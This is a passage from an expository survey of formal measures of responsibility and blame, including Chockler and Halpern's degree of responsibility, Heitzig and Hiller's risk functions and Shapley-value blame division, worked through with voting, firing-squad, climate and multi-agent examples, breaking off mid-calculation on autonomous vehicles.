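In the trolley cases every effect is certain, and the test depends only on whether one world is at least as good as another, so the order of the utilities is enough. We could count five deaths as −500 and six as −501, and the agent would intend exactly the same things. But the order must include some worlds that no available act could produce, such as the one in which the lever stays where it is and all six people live.

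Uncertainty changes this, because the test then compares expected utilities, which depend on the sizes of differences. Suppose Louis gets 90 units for Rufus's death and 10 for Sibella's, with the same 0.1 chance of jail and a utility of −200 for going there. Planting the bomb is worth 80. With Rufus's death fixed, not planting it is worth 90, so Louis would not plant it, and Sibella's death is a side effect. Now suppose the two deaths are worth 70 and 30 to him. Planting the bomb is still worth 80, but with Rufus's death fixed, not planting it is worth only 70, so he would still plant it. He would refrain only if both deaths were fixed, so he intends to affect both.

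Louis ranks all the possible worlds in the same order in both cases. He most prefers the world in which both Rufus and Sibella die and he stays free, then those in which only Rufus dies, only Sibella dies, and neither dies. He ranks the worlds in which he goes to jail below these, in the same sequence. An observer who knew only this order could not tell whether he intended Sibella's death. If there were no risk of jail, the order would be enough. If Rufus's death were held fixed, Louis would get 90 or 70 units for not planting the bomb, both less than the 100 for planting it, so he would intend both deaths in either case.

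Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention that one could replace expected utility with another decision rule, such as maximin, which selects the act whose worst possible result is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of the worlds, even under uncertainty. But if Louis followed maximin, he would never plant the bomb, because the worst result of planting it is that he goes to jail. A test of intention based on maximin would therefore misdescribe anyone who, like Louis, takes a risk for a gain.

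## Measures that use no utilities

Maximin requires a ranking of outcomes, but several responsibility measures do not. They need only a yes-or-no description of an outcome, such as "the swimmer is injured", and a way to work out who made a difference to it. The modeller no longer has to choose $N$ or decide what a van is worth, but can no longer excuse anyone on the grounds that acting otherwise would have required too great a sacrifice.

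### Counting changes

Chockler and Halpern's 2004 paper, *Responsibility and Blame*, starts from a problem with the simplest test for causation, on which an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In an 11–0 vote no single vote passes this test, so nobody's vote caused the result. Chockler and Halpern therefore use a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some contingency, such as five other people voting differently. The degree of responsibility is

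$$dr = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of variables that must change before the outcome depends on the agent's act. An act that is not a cause scores 0. This gives the scores we saw earlier, 1 for each majority voter at 6–5 and 1/6 at 11–0. At 1001–0 each voter scores 1/501. Since the formula grades how close an agent came to being decisive, Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

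The value of $k$ depends on the variables in the model. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model records only who threw, the bottle's breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw until Billy's is removed, so she scores 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's did not, which requires no change, and she scores 1. But we must then imagine that without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock still misses with nothing in its way. A modeller who rules this out as unreasonable gets 1/2 again. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it focuses debate on which model better describes the world. This is less reassuring when people already agree about what happened but their models give Suzy different scores.

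The degree of blame, as we saw, is the expected degree of responsibility, given the agent's probabilities before the act:

$$db = \sum_s \Pr(s)\, dr(s)$$

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Exactly one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullet, they all have a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had a blank would have a degree of blame of 0, even though he killed the prisoner.

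In Beckers's firing squad, by contrast, all ten rifles are loaded and each marksman is certain that the others will kill the victim. Whereas $\delta$ was 0 for everyone, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each marksman a degree of responsibility, and of blame, of 1/10, because nine shots would have to be removed before the tenth made a difference. This avoids the conclusion that nobody is responsible, but it also makes a man who knows he is firing a live bullet no more to blame than one who will probably fire a blank.

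Where only one person's act can matter, the degree of blame equals $\delta$. If Marta and Jonas each expected the other to stand still, their scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and no mitigation factor reduces them. Someone who could have stopped the trailer with the same probability by pressing a button would have the same degree of blame as Marta. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They say that Truman was partly to blame for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether his decision was morally reprehensible requires looking at what else he could have done.

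Counting changes also ignores their size. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. Chockler and Halpern think the first person should intuitively bear more responsibility. They give both people a score of 1/2, which looks like a slip. Removing either load would save the porch, so their definition gives both a score of 1. They propose giving each variable a weight and dividing the weight of the agent's variable by the combined weight of that variable and any others that must change. Both people would still score 1 here, because no other variable must change. If the porch could hold only 50 pounds, the weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. A voter on the winning side likewise scores 1 whether the result is 1–0 or 100–99. Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value, a way to divide a group total, as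 a possible way to distinguish these two cases.

Some legal principles do not divide responsibility among those who caused the damage. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle simultaneously and either rock alone would have broken it, Suzy and Billy each score 1/2 for responsibility. But in American tort law, as Chockler and Halpern note, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the damage. If Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

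Using a degree of blame to set a payment requires putting a value on the harm. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises his neighbour's probability of catching a cold from 0.2 to 0.3. Given that the neighbour then catches a cold, the probability that the spraying made the difference is 1/3. This is Joe's degree of blame if we use what people know after the event. To turn it into damages of $100, we must also assume that a cold costs $300.

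### Who could have prevented it

Braham and van Hees's causal condition uses the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act passes if it belongs to some set of actual acts that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that act. In an 11–0 vote, any six votes were enough, so every vote passes. The test has no degrees, so a voter in an 11–0 majority is as much a cause as one in a 6–5 majority. To be responsible, the voter must also meet the other two conditions, which are an autonomous choice and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

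Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, also give a yes-or-no answer but use a stricter condition, holding an agent responsible for a bad outcome only if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. In their example, 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river, and two factories each dump all they have. If factory A has 20 kg and factory B has 10 kg, only A is responsible, because B could not have saved the fish by holding back. If both have 10 kg, either could have saved the fish, so both are responsible.

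If both have 20 kg and decide at the same time, neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival. The fish die and nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. This result is based on what each agent could have guaranteed alone. Each factory would score 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, which depends on how much would have to change before the agent's choice mattered.

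Jiang and Naumov narrow the gap by having the factories act in turn. Suppose that A decides first and B sees the decision. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could now have saved the fish. If A dumps, there is still a gap, but A could have avoided it by holding back, since B would then have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible. With a third factory that also has 20 kg and acts last, A's responsibility becomes third-order. They prove that when $n$ agents each act once in turn, someone always has responsibility of order $n$ or lower. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, also finds that higher-order responsibility closes the gap in a more general kind of game.

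This always identifies somebody as responsible, but it blames A for making it impossible to blame B, whereas people would blame A for poisoning the fish. Jiang and Naumov prefer higher orders to blaming a group because they think group responsibility lets members shift the blame to one another. The result still gives no way to compare A's third-order responsibility with another agent's first-order responsibility.

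Responsibility gaps are hard to avoid in voting procedures. According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees proved in 2018 that, among certain procedures for group decisions, any procedure that avoids both gaps and fragmented responsibility is a dictatorship.

The accounts in this subsection also have trouble with chance. Marta's van would have stopped the trailer only nine times in ten, so she could not have guaranteed that it would stop, and Jiang and Naumov's test would clear her. NESS can fail for a similar reason, because when the outcome depends partly on chance, all the actual decisions together may not guarantee it.

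### Raising the probability

Heitzig and Hiller quote the philosopher Peter Vallentyne (2008), who takes the relevant causal connection to be that a choice "increases the objective chance that the outcome will occur". They adopt this view but, unlike Vallentyne, do not refer to agents' beliefs about the probabilities. One objection is that a choice can raise the probability of harm without causing any, as when a lit fuse fizzles out. Heitzig and Hiller accept this and would still hold the person who lit the fuse responsible.

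Their decision trees distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. At a probability node the chances are known, while at an ambiguity node we know only what might happen. They treat other people's choices like ambiguity nodes. The modeller marks some outcomes as ethically undesired but assigns no payoffs.

One of their functions measures responsibility by the risk a group took. A strategy $\sigma$ fixes all of the group's remaining decisions. A scenario $\zeta$ fixes the other people's choices and resolves any ambiguity, so that only chance remains. Let $\ell(\varepsilon \mid v, \sigma, \zeta)$ be the resulting probability of an undesired outcome, starting from node $v$. The best the group could do in that scenario is

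$$\omega(v,\zeta) = \min_\sigma \ell(\varepsilon \mid v,\sigma,\zeta)$$

If choosing act $a$ at $v$ leads to node $v_a$, the risk taken is the largest amount by which the choice could have worsened this optimum, over all the scenarios that the person choosing could not rule out:

$$\varrho(v,a) = \max_\zeta \bigl[\omega(v_a,\zeta) - \omega(v,\zeta)\bigr]$$

Backward responsibility is the sum of these risks over all the decisions the group made on the way to the outcome.

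If Marta stands still, Jonas's standing still raises the probability of injury from 0.5 to 1. If she drives, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.1. His score is the larger difference, 0.5, whatever he believed about her. Marta's score, by the same method, is 0.9. The best strategy for the two as a group was for both to act, which would have made the probability of injury 0.05. Neither acted, so the probability was 1 and the group's score is 0.95. The individual scores add up to 1.4, which is more than the group's score, so we cannot read them as shares of the group's responsibility.

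The function also gives voters much higher scores than $1/(1+k)$ does. In a two-option election, everyone who votes for the undesired option scores 1, even if it wins 11–0, because each took the risk of casting the deciding vote.

Sometimes every choice is risky. Heitzig and Hiller imagine humanity in the 1970s, unsure whether the planet is heading for dangerous warming or an ice age, and choosing between high and low emissions. Each choice would be disastrous in one scenario and harmless in the other, so each carries a risk of 1. Humanity is then fully responsible even if it guesses right. To avoid this result, another of their functions measures negligence, by subtracting the smallest risk available at the time:

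$$\Delta\varrho(v,a) = \varrho(v,a) - \min_{a'} \varrho(v,a')$$

Humanity's score is now 0 for either choice.

Heitzig and Hiller compare these functions with three others. Strict causation assigns full responsibility to whoever made the undesired outcome certain. The guaranteed-probability function measures how much a choice raised the minimum probability of that outcome across all combinations of future choices and ambiguous events. The worst-case function measures how much the choice raised the lowest worst-case probability that the group could still secure. They test all five functions against axioms, which are properties that one might want a responsibility function to have.

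| Axiom | Strict causation | Guaranteed probability | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chance or ambiguity, some group is responsible for every avoidable bad outcome | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Every group has a way to avoid all responsibility | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A group is never less responsible than part of it | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Firing a gun that turns out to be empty carries full responsibility | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
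| Two decisions in a row by one agent can count as one | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| It does not matter whether ambiguity comes before or after a choice | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Less ambiguity never means more forward responsibility | not applicable | no | no | yes | no |

No function meets every axiom, but violating an axiom is not always a defect. For example, someone who hesitates to help a heart-attack victim and then walks away has arguably failed the victim twice, so counting the two decisions as one may be wrong.

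The negligence function has a more serious problem when people can choose to stay ignorant. Suppose humanity could have found out which danger was real but declined. In each scenario some choice would still have avoided disaster, so declining carries no risk by the formula above. The guess that follows carries no more than the minimum risk, so the total is 0. The worst-case function gives declining a score of 1, because learning would have reduced the worst-case probability of disaster from 1 to 0. Heitzig and Hiller wanted to stop people from dodging responsibility by appealing to uncertainty, but the negligence function seems to allow it.

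In a later paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) split the calculation into two steps. They first assign each decision by a group member a contribution from 0 to 1, then combine the contributions into a group score, also from 0 to 1. In the earlier functions, repeated failures could push the total above 1. Some axioms that set a minimum for members' contributions conflict with others that set a maximum, so the paper gives two measures, one for each set. It also shows that only one way of combining the contributions satisfies a particular list of axioms. The project page of MATH+, a mathematics research centre in Berlin, calls one axiom on that list, linearity in each component, "rather strong".

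### Where the values went

Heitzig and Hiller leave out preferences because they think responsibility depends on causation, whereas welfare depends on preferences, and because they are not trying to predict what rational agents will do. Their scores therefore don't depend on how much to discount future climate damage, which economists dispute. A delay affects responsibility only if it changes the probability of harm.

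Their functions are still consequentialist about blame. All of them satisfy two axioms that Heitzig and Hiller label consequentialist: acts matter only for their actual or potential consequences, and outcomes matter only for whether they are undesired. Doing nothing is therefore no different in itself from acting. Hiller and colleagues likewise leave duties out of a member's contribution. A lifeguard who had promised to watch the slipway would get the same score as a passing cyclist with the same chance to help.

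The modeller also has to decide which outcomes are undesired. Suppose a government can choose policy X, which leads to 1.9 °C of warming for certain, or policy Y, which leads to 1.4 °C with probability 0.6 and 2.1 °C with probability 0.4. If the threshold for "undesired" is 2 °C, Y has a 0.4 probability of an undesired outcome and X has none, so choosing Y carries a responsibility of 0.4. If the threshold is 1.5 °C, X is certain to have an undesired outcome and Y still has a probability of 0.4, so choosing X carries a responsibility of 0.6.

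| Undesired means warming above | Responsibility for choosing X | Responsibility for choosing Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 °C | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2.0 °C | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 °C | 0 | 0 |

The physical forecasts are the same in every row. Knowing only that less warming is better is not enough to choose between the rows or between the policies, since Y might turn out better or worse than X. The threshold makes it possible to rank the policies by treating all outcomes on the same side of it as equally bad. If Y's bad result were 4 °C instead of 2.1 °C, its score in the third row would still be 0.4.

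A threshold is in effect a utility function with two levels, 0 for acceptable outcomes and −1 for undesired ones. The responsibility scores in the table are then the losses in expected utility from choosing the worse policy. With only two levels, there is only one difference in utility and no other to compare it with, so the distinction between ordinal and cardinal utilities disappears. Heitzig and Hiller therefore don't need cardinal utilities, but only because they ignore every difference between outcomes except whether they are acceptable.

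This is reasonable when the outcomes fall into two kinds. A prisoner is either dead or alive, and an ice sheet may or may not pass a point of irreversible melting. In one of Heitzig and Hiller's examples, each country proposes a global emissions cap, and the median proposal is adopted. The undesired event is that part of the climate system tips. The risk and negligence functions set a single country's responsibility equal to the probability of tipping under the cap it proposed. The threshold comes from physics, but the modeller still has to decide that only tipping matters.

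Warming has no such obvious dividing line, so a modeller might use both thresholds. Suppose crossing 1.5 °C counts for $w$ and crossing 2 °C for a further $1-w$. Policy X then has an expected badness of $w$ and policy Y has 0.4, so X is worse if $w$ exceeds 0.4. But this is the same as assigning utilities of 0 to 1.4 °C, $-w$ to 1.9 °C and −1 to 2.1 °C. To choose $w$, the modeller has to say how bad the step from 1.4 to 1.9 °C is compared with the step from 1.9 to 2.1 °C, which is a judgement about cardinal utility.

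## Blame as a share of the group's lost value

Once outcomes have cardinal utilities, a modeller can calculate how much value a group's conduct lost and divide that amount among its members. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) do this for agents that act over time and share one reward. They call their approach consequentialist, and it also needs cardinal utilities because the amount they divide is a difference between two expected rewards.

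### The loss

At each step the agents observe the state of their environment and choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action determines a reward for the whole group and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a joint policy $\pi$, meaning the expected sum of the rewards, with later rewards discounted. If $\pi^b$ is what the agents actually did and $\pi^*$ is the best they could have done together, the loss is

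$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^b)$$

We also need to know how much of this loss each part of the group could have prevented. For any set of agents $S$, let $\Delta_S$ be the most that $S$ could have added to the expected return while everyone else kept to their actual policies.

If we treat the original utilities as shared, the slipway case is a single-step game of this kind. The expected utility is −10 if neither acts, −7 if only Marta does, −5 if only Jonas does and −6.5 if both do. The best plan is therefore for Jonas to pull the handbrake and Marta to leave her van where it is. Since neither acted, the loss is 5. Marta alone could have recovered 3 of this and Jonas alone all 5, which is also the most they could have recovered together. The van now counts as part of the group's loss, not as Marta's personal sacrifice, so nothing corresponds to the mitigation factor.

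### Five ways to divide it

The simplest method sets each agent's blame equal to its marginal contribution, $\Delta_i$, the improvement the agent could have made alone. We used this crude measure earlier to compare Marta and Jonas. It assigns them 3 and 5, a total of 8, although the group lost only 5.

The Shapley value avoids this double counting. Imagine that the agents join a reformed group one at a time, and that after each arrival the members do the best they can together. We charge each agent for the improvement that its arrival makes possible, then average over all the orders in which the agents could arrive:

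$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}} - \Delta_S\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents. If Marta joins first she adds 3, and if she joins second she adds nothing, so her blame is 1.5. Jonas adds 5 if he joins first and 2 if he joins second, so his blame is 3.5. Marta gets some blame even though she stands still in the best plan, because she could have helped if Jonas had not.

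The Banzhaf index averages the same improvements but gives every set $S$ the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. It equals the Shapley value when there are two agents, but the two can differ when there are more, and the Banzhaf scores don't always add up to the loss.

Max-efficient rationality distributes as much blame as possible without giving the members of any subgroup more in total than that subgroup could have recovered. In the slipway case, this fixes the total at 5 but not the shares. Marta could get anything from 0 to 3, with the rest going to Jonas, so the modeller needs a further rule to choose a split.

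Triantafyllou and colleagues add a new method, average participation. For each possible subgroup, it gives the pivotal members equal shares of what the subgroup could have recovered, then averages the results across subgroups. An agent is pivotal if it could increase what at least one set of agents can recover. Marta and Jonas are both pivotal, so Marta's blame is $(3 + 2.5)/3 = 1.83$ and Jonas's is $(5 + 2.5)/3 = 2.5$.

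| Method | Marta | Jonas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Banzhaf index | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 to 3 | 5 to 2 | 5 |
| Average participation | 1.83 | 2.5 | 4.33 |

### What a division should satisfy

To choose between the methods, Triantafyllou and colleagues list properties that one might expect a division of blame to have. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to exactly the loss. Validity is weaker and requires only that their sum not exceed the loss. Symmetry requires equal blame for two agents who would add the same amount to every set of other agents. Invariance requires zero blame for an agent who would add nothing to any set.

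Max-efficient rationality has rationality as its constraint. Contribution monotonicity requires that if an agent would add at least as much to every set in one situation as in another, the agent gets at least as much blame in the first situation as in the second.

Their paper introduces performance monotonicity. This property requires that an agent's blame not rise if only that agent changes its policy and the expected return does not fall.

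| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | no | weaker version |
| Rationality | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
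| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | no | weaker version |

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together. People who recommend it usually rely on this result, but the result is only as persuasive as those three properties, which do not include performance monotonicity.

### Doing better and getting more blame

No method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity at once. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The group's reward depends on the pair of choices:

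| | Second plays 0 | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| First plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents play 0. The group gets 0 when it could have had 2, so the loss is 2. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss by playing 2. Their positions are identical, so by symmetry they get equal blame. By efficiency, their blame must sum to 2, so each gets 1.

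Now suppose the first agent plays 1 and the second still plays 0. The reward rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. The second agent can no longer do anything about it, because the reward is 0.9 whatever she plays. If the first agent switched to 2, the group would get 2 without any change from her, so she adds nothing to any set and invariance gives her zero. By efficiency, the first agent must take the whole 1.1. He has improved the result and his blame has risen from 1 to 1.1, which performance monotonicity forbids. (If the middle reward were 1.1 instead of 0.9, his blame would fall to 0.9.)

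The higher score is easier to defend as a larger share of the blame than as a larger amount of it. When both agents played 0, each could have rescued the group, so they shared the blame for failing to. By playing 1, the first agent became the only one who could still have rescued it, which explains why his share grew from half to all. But if the scores set penalties, the larger amount would make him better off leaving the group with nothing.

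Marginal contribution gives up efficiency. When both agents play 0, it blames each of them 2, which adds up to twice the loss. The first agent's blame falls to 1.1 when he plays 1. Average participation blames each agent 1 at first, and the first agent's blame then falls to 0.73. However, it makes violations of performance monotonicity rarer without ruling them out, because it guarantees the property only when the same agents are pivotal before and after the change. Here the second agent stops being pivotal. If the middle reward were 0.4, the loss after the first agent's improvement would be 1.6, and his blame under average participation would rise from 1 to 1.07.

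### The gridworld and the graph

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two simulated environments. In the first, two agents steer one actor across an 8×8 grid. The actor starts in the top row or the left column, and reaching the goal in the opposite corner earns a reward of 1. An ordinary cell deducts 0.01 from the reward, a slightly worse kind deducts 0.02 and a hazardous cell deducts 0.5. The first agent chooses the moves, sometimes following a policy that treats the worse cells as ordinary. The second agent can replace a move with the correct one, but each replacement deducts 0.05. It plans its interventions using an estimate of the first agent's reliability, and the experimenters varied that estimate.

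The group does best when the second agent's estimate is accurate, so its blame should be lowest there. This was true under marginal contribution, max-efficient rationality and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. The formula explains why. With two agents, the second agent's Shapley value is

$$\beta_2 = \tfrac12\,\Delta_{\{2\}} + \tfrac12\,\bigl(\Delta - \Delta_{\{1\}}\bigr)$$

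The first half is zero if the second agent has done the best it could given the first agent's actual behavior. The second half is the value the group would still lose through the second agent's policy if the first agent were perfect. Interventions that are worth 0.05 with a careless partner would be wasted on a perfect one. The Shapley value therefore in effect assigns the second agent blame for preparing for its partner's mistakes, and the agent can lower its score by intervening less than it should.

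The second environment tests coordination. Four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 move through a graph with an upper and a lower level, choosing a level at each step. At each of four steps, the group earns 1 if the combined weight of the agents choosing the lower level reaches a threshold, and loses 1 otherwise. All four agents always choose the upper level. With a discount factor of 0.99, the group's lost value is about 7.88. A subgroup can recover all of it if its combined weight reaches the threshold, and none otherwise.

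The experimenters used thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10, which require at least one, two, three and four agents to cooperate. We can calculate the total blame from these settings, and the results fit the pattern that Triantafyllou and colleagues report:

| Agents needed | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
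| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

Under marginal contribution, the agents' total blame is four times the group's loss when any one agent could have prevented it, and zero when prevention required two. Under average participation, total blame never exceeds the loss, but it is very small when everybody's help was needed, which is when a failure to cooperate matters most. Only the Shapley value always makes total blame equal to the loss.

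The Shapley value also does not divide blame in proportion to the weights. When two agents are needed, the agents with weights 4 and 3 take 7/12 and 3/12 of the blame, and the other two take 1/12 each. No group can reach the threshold of 7 without the heaviest agent. The agents with weights 2 and 1 make a difference only when both join the heaviest agent, so their shares are equal.

In practice, an assessor has to estimate the agents' policies from records of what they did. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an agent should not receive more blame merely because the assessor is unsure. They name this requirement after William Blackstone, the English jurist who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to punishing one innocent person. Calculating the Shapley value from a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Giving each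 agent the lowest score compatible with any plausible set of policies avoids this, but the total blame then falls well short of the loss. Under this cautious approach, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame to anyone, even when the possible errors were fairly small. Average participation stayed closest to the scores it would give with full knowledge, perhaps partly because it assigns less blame to begin with.

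### Dividing a group's blameworthiness

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blameworthiness rather than its lost value. They first compute how blameworthy the whole group is for a particular outcome, then use the Shapley value to divide that score among its members. Suppose 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each is confident that at least 10 others will overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. As with the firing squad, each man's $\delta$ is close to 0. His belief was also reasonable, since it turned out to be true. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, each fisherman therefore gets little blame, even though the group destroyed the fishery.

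Friedenberg and Halpern ask what the group could have arranged and how much it would have cost. The fishermen might have installed sensors to monitor catches, or lobbied for a legal limit. Modelling all these possibilities in detail would be very difficult, so the definition represents each one only by its expected cost and the probabilities it would produce. The group's degree of blameworthiness is then calculated with the individual formula, with coordination in place of a single act. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, coordination would cost so much that the score would be near 0. If a cheap system of fines would have worked, the score would be near 1. The score depends on whether the fishermen could have paid for the fines, even if they did not want to.

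The Shapley value then divides this score. Friedenberg and Halpern justify it with axioms close to those above, namely efficiency, symmetry and a version of contribution monotonicity. They also note that Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which the damage one wrongdoer causes depends on what earlier ones did, and found that it agreed well with some case law.

If all 100 fishermen are in the same position and the group's score is 1, each gets 0.01. That is more than under the individual formula, but still very little for someone who knowingly helped to wipe out a fishery. The score also shrinks as more people take part. In a village of 1,000 fishermen in the same situation, each would get 0.001. The problem comes from efficiency, which makes individual blame a share of a fixed total. Heitzig and Hiller doubt that responsibility works this way. The philosopher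 David Cooper (1968) made a related point by comparing a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which depends on how the ingredients combine and cannot be divided among them. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that he would probably reject efficiency.

Their main numerical example is a seven-member committee in which a bill needs four votes to pass. Five members vote no, so the bill fails. The first of these five thought that each of the other six members had a 0.6 chance of voting yes. She also thought that $n$ members applying social pressure could raise each of these chances by $5n$ percentage points at a cost of $100n$, and that changing her own vote would cost a further 2,000. Given these beliefs, pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chance of passing by 0.453 at a cost of 700. The group's score is 0.390, so $N$ must be 5,000, since $0.453 \times 4{,}300/5{,}000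 = 0.390$. Her own score is 0.073.

The other members' scores vary with their beliefs and costs. A member with the same beliefs, who could have changed her vote at a cost of 500, scores 0.120. The group's score is still 0.390 because its best plan does not require her to change her vote, but her own score is higher because some smaller groups would have needed her to. Another member thought pressure would add only $3n$ points. This lowers the group's score to 0.317 but raises her own to 0.079, because her vote matters more when the others can do less to save the bill. A member who shared the first member's beliefs and costs but voted yes still scores 0.022 for not putting pressure on her colleagues.

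Dividing blameworthiness instead of lost value does not avoid the impossibility result. The game with acts 0, 1 and 2 shows this if its rewards are halved and treated as probabilities of avoiding a disaster, and if every act and every form of coordination is free. When both agents play 0, disaster is certain and each agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.5. If the first agent plays 1 instead, the probability of disaster falls to 0.55, but his degree of blameworthiness rises to 0.55.

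### Groups that could have avoided the outcome

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, also use the Shapley value but assign no utilities. Their model is a tree of decisions and chance events in which each endpoint records only whether the outcome happened. They give a group of agents the value 1 if it could have avoided the outcome and 0 if it could not, then use the Shapley value to divide the 1 among the individuals.

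"Could have avoided" has three meanings in their account. A group has forward responsibility if, at the start of the tree before anyone has moved, it has a strategy that is certain to prevent the outcome. It has strategic responsibility if, somewhere along the path events took, it could have guaranteed prevention given what it knew. It has causal responsibility if it would have prevented the outcome by acting differently while the other agents' strategies and the results of chance stayed fixed, whether or not it could have known this.

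Suppose a car accident leaves three victims who will each die without first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. The outcome being assessed is that at least one victim dies. If the first and third bystanders help and the other two do not, the fourth has a strategic responsibility of 1, because she could see when she arrived that two victims were receiving help and that the third depended on her. The second bystander has a strategic responsibility of 0, because he could not be sure that enough people would help after him.

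Suppose that only the first bystander helps, and that the others would have refused whatever happened. The causal scores are 0 for the first and 1/3 for each of the others, since any two of them could have saved the remaining victims. Suppose instead that the fourth would have helped after seeing the third help. The third could then have saved both victims by setting an example, so the third's score rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

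The Shapley value uses more information here than Chockler and Halpern's $1/(1+k)$. In another example by Baier and colleagues, the first and third of three players can avoid the outcome together, and so can the second and third. A measure based only on the size of the smallest successful group would give all three players 1/2. The Shapley value gives 1/6 to each of the first two and 2/3 to the third, who belongs to both groups.

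Baier and colleagues also reject the model that makes Suzy solely responsible for the broken bottle, because nobody decided that Billy's rock would miss. They compare only what people could have chosen to do, so they hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They add that if two assassins shot someone at the same moment, we would not excuse the one whose bullet arrived second.

Without utilities, the scores cannot reflect how bad the result was. When only the first bystander helps, two victims die and the last two bystanders have causal scores of 1/3 each. If the second bystander had also helped, only one victim would have died, but their scores would have risen to 1/2 each. If we instead divide the lost value, counting each death as a loss of 1, their scores fall from 2/3 when two victims die to 1/2 when one does. Baier and colleagues warn that their scores compare agents only within one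 course of events, so this is not a mistake on their part, but an insurer or a court comparing two accidents would need a different measure.

Chance also causes difficulties, as it did for Jiang and Naumov. Even together, Marta and Jonas could not have guaranteed the swimmer's safety, so neither has any forward responsibility. Causal responsibility depends on what would have saved the swimmer that day. If the van was the only thing that would have worked, Marta scores 1 and Jonas scores 0.

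The calculation is not easy without utilities either. Baier and colleagues prove that checking whether a given group could have avoided the outcome takes only polynomial time in the size of the tree. But an individual's score depends on every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each extra agent, so twenty agents form more than a million.

### Agents who expect to be responsible

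All these methods score agents after the event. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) ask what agents would do if they knew responsibility would be divided this way and cared about their own share.

In Mu and Najib's example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in snow. Each can brake or drive on. If they brake, the first has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second has a 0.6 chance. They collide only if neither stops. For any group of agents, Mu and Najib compute the probability of the bad outcome if that group sticks to its actual strategy and everyone else does their best to prevent it. An agent's degree of responsibility is the Shapley value of these probabilities.

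Suppose both vehicles drive on. A collision is then certain. If only the first were committed to driving on and the second tried to prevent the collision, the probability would be 0.6. In the reverse case it would be 0.2, and if both braked it would be 0.12. The first vehicle's degree of responsibility is

$$\tfrac12(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.2) = 0.64$$

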